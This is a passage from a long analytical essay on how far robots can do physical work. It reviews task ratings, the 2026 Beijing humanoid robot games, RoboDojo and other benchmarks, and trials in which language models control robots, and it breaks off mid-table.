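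For each task, the review covers the best robot of any shape, but only if it perceives, decides and acts without human control. This excludes most industrial robots in use today. A welding arm that joins the same two car parts thousands of times doesn't count, although it has taken over a physical task from people. The review therefore gives little information about how much physical work machines do in total.

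Rivière and Denain look at reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new objects and places. They then put each task into one of five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | In commercial use, with proven economic value | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | In real use, but only in a few places or for limited purposes | Delivering food; transporting a person through a building |
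| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work reasonably reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, but with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

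They consider transfer the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use a robot trained for one task in one setting. Speed worries them less, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument works better for homes than for workplaces. Someone who is out all afternoon may not care how long the robot takes to fold the towels. But 20 hours is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so a robot that is 3 to 10 times slower than a worker still gets less done in a day.

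### Warehouse picking, laundry and furniture

The standard for warehouse picking is over 99% reliability with soft, rigid, light and heavy items. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves things like books and bags of sweets in and out of storage at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Rivière and Denain conclude from interviews with roboticists that such robots are over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%, which means fewer than ten failures a day, possibly only one, for a robot that handles 1,000 items a day.

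Engineers can design a warehouse around its robots, and Vulcan works in an area without people. Not every picking robot does so well. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds to put each box into a chute, and Galbot had to train it on every new product. (Galbot said that its newer deployments are twice as fast.)

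The standard for folding laundry is looser. The robot may take ten times as long as a person, and the result only has to satisfy an average person. Robots from Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains general-purpose robot policies, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were accepted. Rivière and Denain still rated the task only "validated in lab" because towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes, and robots had shown only limited ability to fold new types of clothing.

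Part of that assessment is now out of date. The robotics company Sunday reports that its 2026 model ACT-2 folds laundry with 99.1% success in various places not in its training data. That is well beyond what Rivière and Denain found in February, although the higher classes also require paid use in homes.

Folding is also only one part of doing the laundry. According to *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026), no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to drying and ironing them. The same robot may therefore pass if an assessor lists the task as "fold laundry" but fail if the assessor lists it as "do the laundry".

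For furniture assembly, the robot has to build a piece comparable to an IKEA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person takes, without having trained on that piece of furniture. The closest attempt Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that holds planks in position while a person does all the screwing. It works with only one kind of plank, and the last plank has special handles for it to grip.

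### One task in eleven, or half of them

The review doesn't combine its ratings into a coverage figure, but several are easy to calculate from its classes. The figures in the next table weight all tasks equally and differ only in the pass standard and the task set.

| Lowest class that counts as a pass | All 14 tasks | Without navigation (11) | Household only (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | 2 (14%) | 1 (9%) | 0 |
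| Pilot deployment | 4 (29%) | 1 (9%) | 0 |
| Validated in lab | 7 (50%) | 4 (36%) | 2 (33%) |
| Significant limits in lab | 12 (86%) | 9 (82%) | 5 (83%) |

Three of the four tasks in pilot or production use are navigation. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation is more forgiving, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking is in pilot or production use, so one in eleven is the better starting point for judging whether robots can replace workers who handle things. Driverless cars are not among the 14 tasks, and adding them as a deployed navigation task would raise the total to five of 15 but leave the handling figure at one in eleven.

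The ratings are also less consistent than they appear in the table. Kitchen cleaning is rated in a low class partly because no single robot has done all three of its subtasks. Transporting a person through a building is rated "pilot deployment", although no single robot has done that whole task either. That rating combines evidence from airport wheelchairs, which may follow fixed routes, with evidence from hospital delivery robots and laboratory robots that open doors. Under the rule used for kitchen cleaning, the number of deployed tasks would probably fall from four to three.

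Newer results would raise the counts instead. Rating laundry folding as a pilot deployment would bring the deployed tasks to five of 14, or two of 11 without navigation. Taking out the trash may also deserve a better rating. In February, no robot had demonstrated removing a bag from an indoor bin, but a newer Physical Intelligence model reliably takes out a trash bag without chore-specific training. If this counts as laboratory validation, robots pass eight of the 14 tasks by that standard instead of seven. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap between 9% and 50%, which is due entirely to the choice of rule.

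### What the robots did in Beijing

The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran from August 22 to 26, 2026, with 2,056 robots from 666 teams. The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reports 51 events, including 30 sports events and 21 that simulated work in places like factories, restaurants and offices.

According to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), robots had to compete autonomously in every sport except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. In the work events, teams could use teleoperation for half the points. If the sports rule had only those two exceptions, 28 of the 51 events (55%) required full autonomy. Huawei, a partner of the games, put the share at "more than 40 per cent", which is consistent with 55% but suggests a stricter count.

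Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds on Tuesday, August 25, and in 8.64 seconds in Wednesday's final. The robot record is therefore 8.64 seconds. Understanding AI's article gives the earlier time, which stood as the record for one day. Usain Bolt's human record, from 2009, is 9.58 seconds, and the winning time at the first robot games in 2025 was 21.50 seconds.

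Much of the improvement that cut the robot's time by 60% in a year was physical. An engineer at the centre that built Tiangong Ultra told People's Daily that hardware largely determines a robot's athletic performance, and that stronger joints had become common since 2025. The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) reports that the makers of Lightning, a rival robot, lengthened its legs by 10 centimetres before the games, a change no human sprinter can make. Hendrycks and colleagues want a measure of intelligence that separates the mind from the quality of its motors, and on such a measure a robot's score shouldn't rise because its legs are longer.

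The sprint also leaves out things a human runner does without thinking, such as stopping and walking off the track. Most of the finalists would have failed if the task had included walking off. Several robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish. Staff sprayed some robots with fire extinguishers and carried nearly all of the finalists away on stretchers.

Table tennis was a better test of control because all 12 teams used the same model of robot, so differences in their results came mainly from their software. Global Times' *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* says a robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a stroke and swing, with no remote control. The event compared robots only with other robots, so it doesn't show how they would do against an average club player.

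### Plugging in a cable

The cable event was much less spectacular than the sprint, but it is more useful for estimating what robots can do at work. According to CCTV's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会线缆连接预赛完赛 14支队伍进入决赛* (2026), a robot had five minutes to connect eight USB cables, with one point for each. It had to recognise which way round the plug went, line it up with the port and press it in with the right force. Fourteen of the 24 teams in the preliminary round reached the final.

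Beijing Daily's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) lists autonomous winners in four of the eight events for robot hands. Cable connection is not among the four, so a teleoperated robot must have won it. Teleoperated points count half, so even a perfect run would have earned that team only four points. If the final used the same scoring as the preliminary round, no autonomous team can have connected more than four of the eight cables, or it would have won.

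This is surprisingly weak compared with some laboratory results. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that inserted four types of connector with 100% success at 27 seconds each. At that pace, eight would take less than four minutes. But those connectors were rigid and didn't twist and sag like a cable. Rivière and Denain also mention humanoid robots at the battery maker CATL that insert connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability. So a robot can do this kind of work well on a production line prepared for it, even though other robots struggle with a similar task in a competition.

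Hardware doesn't explain the difference between autonomous and teleoperated robots very well. Teams using the same commercially available hand, AgiBot's OmniHand, won seven of the eight events, some autonomously and some by teleoperation. The hand was evidently good enough to plug in cables when a person controlled it.

Autonomous robots did much better at driving screws. LinkerBot's winning robot put in 18 screws in five minutes without human help and scored 17 of 18 points, according to HK01's *人形機械人靠「靈心巧手」奏樂、電動裝配 加速中國具身智能落地*. Rivière and Denain had listed tool use among the unproven abilities in furniture assembly, which now looks too pessimistic. Handling varied parts and following a long plan are still unproven, so "early research" may still be the right class for furniture assembly as a whole.

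LinkerBot's preparations also show how fragile such a skill can be. Its engineers told Beijing Daily that they had not fully allowed for the venue's lighting in the preliminary round, and that their result suffered. They trained the vision system on more data, and by the final the robot could work even with the main lights off. It is encouraging that the team solved the problem within days, but people using a robot in a factory or home would want it to handle new lighting without help from several engineers.

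An autonomous robot can win gold after doing less than a teleoperated one, because teleoperated scores count for half. In the event for picking up beans with tweezers, a student moved 71 beans by remote control, and her team came third. If each bean earned one point, her score counted as 35.5, so an autonomous robot could have beaten it with 36 beans. The half weighting makes sense if the organisers want to encourage autonomy, but a reader who wants to compare policies with people needs the unweighted scores.

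### Longer chores, with interruptions

The household event came closer to an ordinary morning at home. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a contest in a Beijing apartment, scored out of 300 points:

| Part of the event | Points |
|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 75 |
| Folding clothes | 100 |
| Washing and hanging laundry | 125 |

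Partway through, each robot also had to stop, take in a parcel and return to its chore. If a person intervened at any point, the whole run counted as teleoperated and the weight fell to 0.5. The hotel event allowed 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock towels and water, remove dirty linen and make the bed, with marks for neatness.

Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports that Galbot's robots won the household, restaurant and retail events autonomously. The household run took them more than 20 minutes. This is good evidence that robots can now carry out a series of chores and resume a chore after an interruption. At the 2025 games, the winner of the hotel cleaning event also worked autonomously, but needed 8 minutes and 21 seconds to throw away nine pieces of trash, according to Hindustan Times' *Before They Can Rule the World*.

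But gold medals only rank the competitors. They don't show how many points out of 300 the winner earned, how often it would succeed in a hundred attempts, or how a person would have done in the same apartment. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, the company with the best results, said that robots can handle clothes after training for that task, but that their success rate may drop with unfamiliar objects or surroundings. Rivière and Denain found the same weakness in transfer in February.

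### Fifteen chores, "beaten in months"

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who used to work at Google X and is now at OpenAI, thought robot competitions were testing the wrong things. In September 2025, he announced a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 manipulation tasks and demonstrated them himself. The tasks included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich from a closed jar, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange.

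Holson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that basic laundry folding is in a "sweet spot" for current techniques, so a robot that can do it won't necessarily manage other chores. He therefore wanted a new list of tasks that would force researchers to develop new abilities, and he expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half.

Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of the chores within three and a half months. Understanding AI says it completed 10, while Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says 11. The company says the robots in its videos worked autonomously, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. Holson called the speed "wild". The robots spread peanut butter and turned a key using only cameras, though he had thought both tasks would require a sense of force. They judged pressure partly from how the bread or the rubber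 on their fingers deformed.

"Beaten in months" is true if beating a challenge means doing it successfully on video. The performance behind the videos was more modest:

| | Physical Intelligence's robots on Holson's tasks |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 52% on average |
| Speed | 4 to 10 times slower than a person on almost all tasks |
| Training for one task | 176 successful examples, or about 8 hours of data, to turn a sock inside out |

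If failures take as much time as successes and do no damage, a robot with a 52% success rate needs about 1.9 attempts per success. If a successful attempt takes 4 to 10 times as long as a person would, each finished task then takes roughly 8 to 19 times as long. That estimate is optimistic for some tasks, because a robot that tears the bread can't try again with the same slice.

A stricter pass standard also reduces the number of tasks beaten. Physical Intelligence's success rates on ten of Holson's 15 tasks average 52%, so they sum to 520 percentage points. At most five of those tasks can therefore meet the 99% reliability standard that Rivière and Denain use for warehouse picking, compared with the 10 or 11 passes in the headlines.

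Eight hours of practice at turning a sock inside out gave the robot little general skill. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting and a different sock might be enough to make it fail. He estimated that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data. That may be changing, since the company Sunday found that a single extra example can teach its ACT-2 model a new behaviour that carries over to other settings.

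In January 2026, Holson published a harder set of chores, including making a bed, hammering a nail and frying an egg sunny-side up. In September, Understanding AI's writer knew of no announced solution to any of them. Robots did make beds and hammer nails in Beijing, but the nail event wasn't among the four hand events that autonomous teams won. As with the cables, a robot arm can evidently hit a nail when a person controls it, but no policy yet does it as well.

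### A day and night in a shop

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, put six humanoids to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store and broadcast the trial live. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, according to Asianet Newsable:

| Task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | 39% |
| Fetching and delivering items | 369 | 21% |
| Inspecting and restocking shelves | 277 | 16% |
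| Making coffee | 147 | 8% |
| Cleaning tables | 128 | 7% |
| Serving hot food | 126 | 7% |

The largest category, greetings, requires no handling of objects, and a loudspeaker with a motion sensor could do a basic version of it. The other 1,047 tasks, spread over 144 robot-hours, come to about one every eight minutes for each robot. The robots probably spent some of that time waiting for customers, especially at night, so this rate does not measure how fast they could work. There is also no count of failed attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the total.

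Two of the six robots struggled. The cleaning robot came across a full trash can on its route, strayed outside the store and didn't find its way back. The shelf-stocking robot couldn't keep up with the shop and didn't notice on its own what needed restocking. But the robots had to keep working through a lunch rush, a night and a breakfast rush, which short demonstrations don't test. Four adequate performances out of six is a respectable result under those conditions, though a shop owner would probably want to know how often staff had to step in.

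### How many years behind workers?

Understanding AI's article concludes that robots will need many years, "maybe even decades", to overcome the obstacles between today's demonstrations and useful work. Besides manipulation and transfer, it emphasises how long jobs take. Impressive demonstrations usually involve tasks that take people a few minutes, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours, and the worker must remember what has already been done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model at the time had a memory of up to 15 minutes. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning, which would leave robot makers to perfect tasks of five to ten minutes. According to the article, the two probably cannot be separated so neatly, because people often change their plan when a small step goes wrong.

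There is plenty of evidence on the other side. Holson designed his tasks to be hard, but he was wrong about how long they would take. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Since then, ACT-2 has done one household chore with about the reliability of a warehouse robot, in rooms it had never seen.

Whether robots match workers depends largely on whether the comparison is with one chore or a whole job. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with 99.1% success at folding laundry, because a robot can do one chore very well and still fail at most others. A cleaner or shop assistant does dozens of different tasks in a day, and a robot replacing either would need to manage nearly all of them.

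Decades seems much too long an estimate for single, common tasks in which mistakes do little harm, and several more of these will probably move from the laboratory into paid use within a few years. "Many years" is more plausible for a robot that takes over a cleaner's whole job in an unfamiliar house, because it would have to work reliably, transfer its skills to a new setting and complete long sequences of work all at once. Still, most of the past year's surprises came from robots learning faster than roboticists expected, so Holson's "at least six" years seems a better guess than twenty.

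## RoboDojo: how robot manipulation is tested in the laboratory

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a laboratory benchmark that measures two things the medals in Beijing didn't show: how often a robot succeeds over repeated trials, and how well people do with the same equipment. It has 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. All are manipulation tasks for a pair of robot arms at a table, so the robot doesn't have to move around a room.

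### The tasks and the trials

The simulated tasks fall into five categories:

| Category | Tasks | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Doing a familiar task in unfamiliar scenes | Folding clothes |
| Precision | 8 | Accurate movement with little room for error | Inserting tubes into narrow holes |
| Long-Horizon | 8 | Completing several dependent steps | Sorting objects into their places |
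| Memory | 6 | Acting on something seen earlier | Copying the order in which another arm filled a basket |
| Open | 8 | Following instructions for tasks not in the training data | Picking up whichever object the instruction names |

Developers get 100 demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks in the first four categories, and none for the Open tasks. To pass an Open task, a policy has to follow a new instruction using skills from other tasks. The Generalization tasks test transfer to new scenes. Half of their trials use the standard scene, and the other half change the lighting, background and objects and add as many as 25 pieces of clutter. The top policy in the first results scored 22 out of 100 in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the changed ones.

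The real tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot, include capping a pen and taking Lego apart. A policy gets ten trials at each real task and 50 at each simulated one. (Most policies get 150 in simulation, because Chen and colleagues train three versions from different random starting points.)

A simulator can restore a scene exactly, but in the laboratory a person has to reset the objects by hand before each trial. The test station keeps the lights, cameras and arms in fixed positions, and its screen overlays a transparent image of the planned layout on the live camera view. The person moves the objects until the two match. Three evaluators later score each recorded trial independently under a double-blind protocol. With the policy π0.5, the 180 real trials took 3.4 hours including resets, or about 67 seconds each.

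### Success rates and partial credit

RoboDojo reports two results for every task. The success rate counts only trials in which the robot finished the whole task. The partial-credit score, out of 100, also counts completed stages.

The score and the success rate can differ a lot. When *SLA* (2026) tested a new policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, the policy scored 41.2 at organising a table but never finished the task. The score helps a developer see whether the robot is getting closer to finishing a task, but the success rate matters more to someone who needs a tidy table. The percentages below are success rates unless otherwise stated.

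Both figures are averages over trials, whereas coverage is the share of tasks that meet a standard. Chen and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate coverage for the real tasks. In July, π0.5 had the best average on those tasks, 12.8%. It reached 50% on only two of the 18, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, so its coverage was 11% at a standard of 50% and zero at a standard of 90%.

### Experts operating the same robots

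RoboDojo's human baseline comes from expert teleoperators. In simulation, three people, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, control the arms through virtual reality under the same time limits and success rules as the policies. On the real robots, the operator moves a second arm of the same type, and the robot copies its movements.

| First results, July 2026 | Best policy | Teleoperators |
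|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Real tasks | 12.8% | 100% |

As with the *RoboWits* puzzles, the operators' results show what the robot's body can do. The operators never failed on the real robots, so the policies' failures on those robots must come from perception, decisions or movement, at least when the robot is working properly.

The 100% is also partly due to how the tasks were chosen. Chen and colleagues collected their real-world training data by teleoperation, with 100 demonstrations per task, so they probably would not have included a task that no operator could do.

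Teleoperation is also a lower standard than human performance by hand. The experts succeeded in only 64% of the simulated Precision trials, and I expect almost anyone would do better handling real tubes directly.

Chen and colleagues have no baseline for people doing the tasks with their bare hands, so how much teleoperated and bare-handed performance differ is unknown. A policy could control the robot as well as the teleoperators do and still be slower and clumsier than a person doing the same job by hand.

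### The leaderboard since July

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the September 10 leaderboard with their own tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. The next table shows the best results in each category alongside the July results.

| Category | Best in July | Best in September | Teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 9.3% | 30.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 87.8% |
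| Precision | 12.0% | 20.4% (G0.5) | 64.0% |
| Long-Horizon | 14.9% | 32.3% (G0.5) | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 47.4% (DM0.5) | 74.3% |
| Open | 1.7% | 31.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 79.8% |
| Best average for one system | 8.8% | 22.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 76.0% |

Scores kept rising in October. In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) let Astra practise on one scene per task before testing it on new scenes. Their system averaged 37.8%, more than any officially verified result at the time. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports that RoboDawn, another system built on a general-purpose model, reached 47.2% after a single demonstration. The gap between AI systems and the teleoperators in simulation shrank from 67 percentage points in early July to 29 within months.

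However, most leading American companies don't submit their models to RoboDojo, as the robotics website Understanding Robots points out. The main exception is Physical Intelligence, whose openly released model, π0.5, dates from 2025. RoboDojo's averages are therefore a poor guide to the best robots in private laboratories, such as Sunday's laundry folder.

### Changing the weights changes the winner

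GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulation leaderboard in September, ahead of 40 policies trained on robot data, although it had not trained on any of RoboDojo's demonstrations. It did best on tasks that needed general knowledge or careful reading of the instruction. It arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while none of the 40 policies reached 5%. But it never completed the tube task, which DM0.5 completed in 59% of trials, and it built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for G0.5.

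The specialised policies may do poorly on Open tasks partly because they pay little attention to instructions. In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed identical scenes with instructions that named a different object each time. Ten policies chose the correct object under every instruction in 3.9% of scenes. Choosing without reading the instructions would have achieved 16%, and an agent using GPT-6 achieved 88%. The ten policies had trained on another benchmark's data, so this is indirect evidence about RoboDojo.

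RoboDojo's overall average gives each category 20% of the weight. A single Memory task therefore counts twice as much as a Generalization task, because there are six of one and twelve of the other. Applying other weights to the September results gives:

| Weighting | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal categories (official) | **22.5%** | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| All 42 tasks equal | **22.5%** | 17.2% | 15.0% |
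| Precision doubled | **19.4%** | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| Precision and Long-Horizon doubled | 17.8% | **19.0%** | 18.2% |
| Open left out | 20.4% | **23.7%** | 18.2% |
| Precision and Long-Horizon only | 6.1% | 18.1% | **26.3%** |

Each of the three systems comes first under some reasonable weighting. A factory that assembles small parts would probably care most about the last row, where Astra is far behind.

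Astra's lead was somewhat more secure than Understanding Robots suggests. The paper suggests that even a couple more tasks of the kind Astra fails might have produced a different leader. But if RoboDojo had included two more Precision tasks and Astra had failed every trial of them, DM0.5 would have needed to succeed in more than 91% of trials on both to overtake it, and its best result on any existing Precision task is 59%. Changing the weight of a whole category has a larger effect. DM0.5 takes the lead once Precision makes up 36% of the total, or once Open makes up less than about 10%.

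The effect also applies to π0.5. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) uses only ten of the 42 tasks, and recalculating π0.5's published results for those ten raises its success rate from 6.9% to 15.7%.

The comparison with Astra was also uneven because Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the policies didn't have. RoboDojo has since listed trained policies and language-model agents separately on its simulation leaderboard. According to *HexaShell* (2026), the agent list also marks whether an agent works alone or directs a trained robot policy. These changes make the comparisons fairer, but each list still depends on the same category weights.

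### What nine successes out of ten can prove

With so few trials on real robots, luck can greatly affect the result on a single task. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends calculating the uncertainty with the Clopper-Pearson method. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a result no better than the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time.

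For nine successes in ten trials, the lower limit is the value of p that solves

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives p = 0.555. The upper limit solves 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.997. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten could therefore be nearly perfect, or it could fail almost every other time.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
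| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 927 of 1,030 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69.2% to 100% |

The fourth row matters for RoboDojo because most of the policies' results on individual real tasks are zero out of ten. A policy with that result could have a true success rate anywhere from zero to nearly a third.

Ten trials also can't establish the 99% reliability that Rivière and Denain expect of a warehouse robot. For the lower confidence limit to reach 99%, the robot would need to succeed 368 times in a row. At RoboDojo's pace of 67 seconds per trial, this would take about seven hours for one task, and 1,030 trials would take 19 hours.

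Averages over all 18 real tasks are more reliable than results for single tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 23 of its 180 trials, and treating these as one sample gives an interval of about 8% to 19% for its success rate. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times for each of three policies, each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the test station gives repeatable results with the same tasks and layouts, but not that a policy would do equally well with different ones.

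More trials wouldn't have settled the argument over Astra either. Its 3.1-point lead from 2,100 trials was probably too large to be luck, but it depended on the weights, and an interval for sampling error doesn't include uncertainty about the weights.

### Comparing policies in pairs

RoboArena compares robot policies without requiring one standard table. Volunteers in different places run two policies on a real robot arm and judge which does better, and RoboArena converts their judgements into Elo ratings. Both policies face the same local conditions, so a badly lit room doesn't automatically favour one of them. The method can also cover many more rooms and objects than RoboDojo's fixed stations.

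A ranking doesn't show whether either policy is any good. If one robot drops the cup halfway to the shelf and the other never picks it up, the first wins. A policy with an Elo lead of 100 points is expected to win about 64% of comparisons, but both policies might fail at most of the tasks. The ratings also don't measure the gap to human performance unless a teleoperator enters the same comparisons.

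Relying on volunteers also causes problems. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to assess policies often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. Teams that can choose which evaluations to finish can distort the ranking. RoboArena now flags policies that have few comparisons. RoboArena's tasks are also mostly picking things up and putting them down, so a high rating is weak evidence that a policy can thread a cable or fold a shirt.

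### Simulated homes and real tables

Simulation makes it practical to test far more tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford, contains about 1,000 simulated household activities, more than any laboratory could easily set up and reset by hand. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a failure rate of roughly 88% for robots on household tasks, which appears to come from this benchmark. If so, the rate was measured in simulated homes and could be higher or lower in real homes.

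BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entrants by the Q-score, which gives partial credit based on the share of a task's sub-goals that a robot completes. The score distinguishes between policies that would all get zero if only full success counted. But a robot that puts away nine of ten dishes and leaves the last on the floor would get most of the credit.

Simulation's main weakness is that it may get friction, weight or contact slightly wrong, and manipulation depends on all three. Ten policies appear on both of RoboDojo's July boards, one for simulation and one for real robots, and their rankings differ. InternVLA-A1, for example, came eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.58 (1 would mean identical order), which is too weak to rule out chance with only ten policies. Chen and colleagues didn't match the simulated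 tasks to the real ones, so the differences may come from the tasks as much as from the simulator.

Simulated scores seem to predict real ones better when the simulator matches the real robot more closely. The robotics company X Square Robot adjusted its simulator until the movements of simulated and real arms given the same commands matched to within millimetres. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, so the simulated scores account for about 70% of the variation in the real ones (0.84² = 0.71). NVIDIA also finds that rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world ratings. But RoboLab and RoboArena both consist largely of picking and placing, so their agreement may not extend to tasks that depend on delicate contact.

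Even on real robots, results depend on the task set. In January 2026, the policy Spirit v1.5 ranked first on RoboChallenge, a benchmark of 30 real-robot tasks, with a success rate of 50.3%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). On RoboDojo's real robots, it succeeded once in 180 trials. Chen and colleagues had trained their own version for the three robot types, so some of the drop may come from that training rather than from harder tasks.

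## Language models put in control of robots

GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulation leaderboard without training on the benchmark's demonstrations. Some of what a language model learns from text, images and code must therefore help it move a robot arm. How much it helps depends on the robot and on how much of the movement the model has to work out itself.

### From motor commands to high-level instructions

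Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models control of simulated machines in *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The machines were an arm in a kitchen, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and simple devices such as a pendulum. The researchers also tried some models on a real four-legged robot.

A model could control a robot in four ways. It could choose motor forces or hand movements one step at a time, write a Python program that then ran without it, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, or instruct a policy that someone else had trained.

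| What the model controlled | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor forces, step by step | Four-legged | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| A Python program it wrote | Four-legged | The best models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Any of the first three methods | Humanoid | No model ever got it up from a collapsed position |
| Hand movements, step by step | Arm | 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
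| Speed and direction, with a trained policy moving the legs | Four-legged | Best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| A trained policy's proposed movements, to accept or change | Arm | Far better than step-by-step control, but worse than the policy alone |

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). MolmoAct, a specialised robot policy, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots.

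Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model prepared its next command, so slowness doesn't explain the failures with the humanoid. More time to think didn't help most models much. Telling them where things were, which a person in the room would see at a glance, did help. A cursor that reported the distance to whatever it pointed at raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the kitchen tasks from 3 in 50 attempts to 16 in 50, and a compass improved navigation for every model tested with it.

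The models had the same trouble with the real robot. Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can but, using a crosshair on the camera image, misplaced it as safely to the left and walked the robot into it. The robot dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

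When supervising a trained policy, MolmoAct, Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models on the standard kitchen tasks because it overruled the policy too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never do alone, it was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts. A general model seems to be most useful on tasks that the policy's training doesn't cover.

By September, this kind of cooperation worked much better. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts on ten RoboDojo tasks, about three times π0.5's published average on those tasks.

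### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the steps with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

On the four steps that both teams finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than ten on average over three trials. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

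Connecting to a camera, reading a laser scanner and writing software that finds a ball in an image are digital tasks, even when the camera is on a robot. Opus 4.7 did badly at the physical part. It could move the robot dog behind the ball and knock it, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back.

How Opus 4.7 compares with people at getting the robot dog to fetch the ball depends on the human baseline. It did no worse than the two teams of novice programmers, who also failed to program the dog to do this. But after a little practice with a hand-held controller, some of the same novices could use the dog to nudge the ball gently back to the start. A colleague with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

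### A humanoid that can play the piano but can't load the washing

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests newer models more broadly, on ten tasks in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
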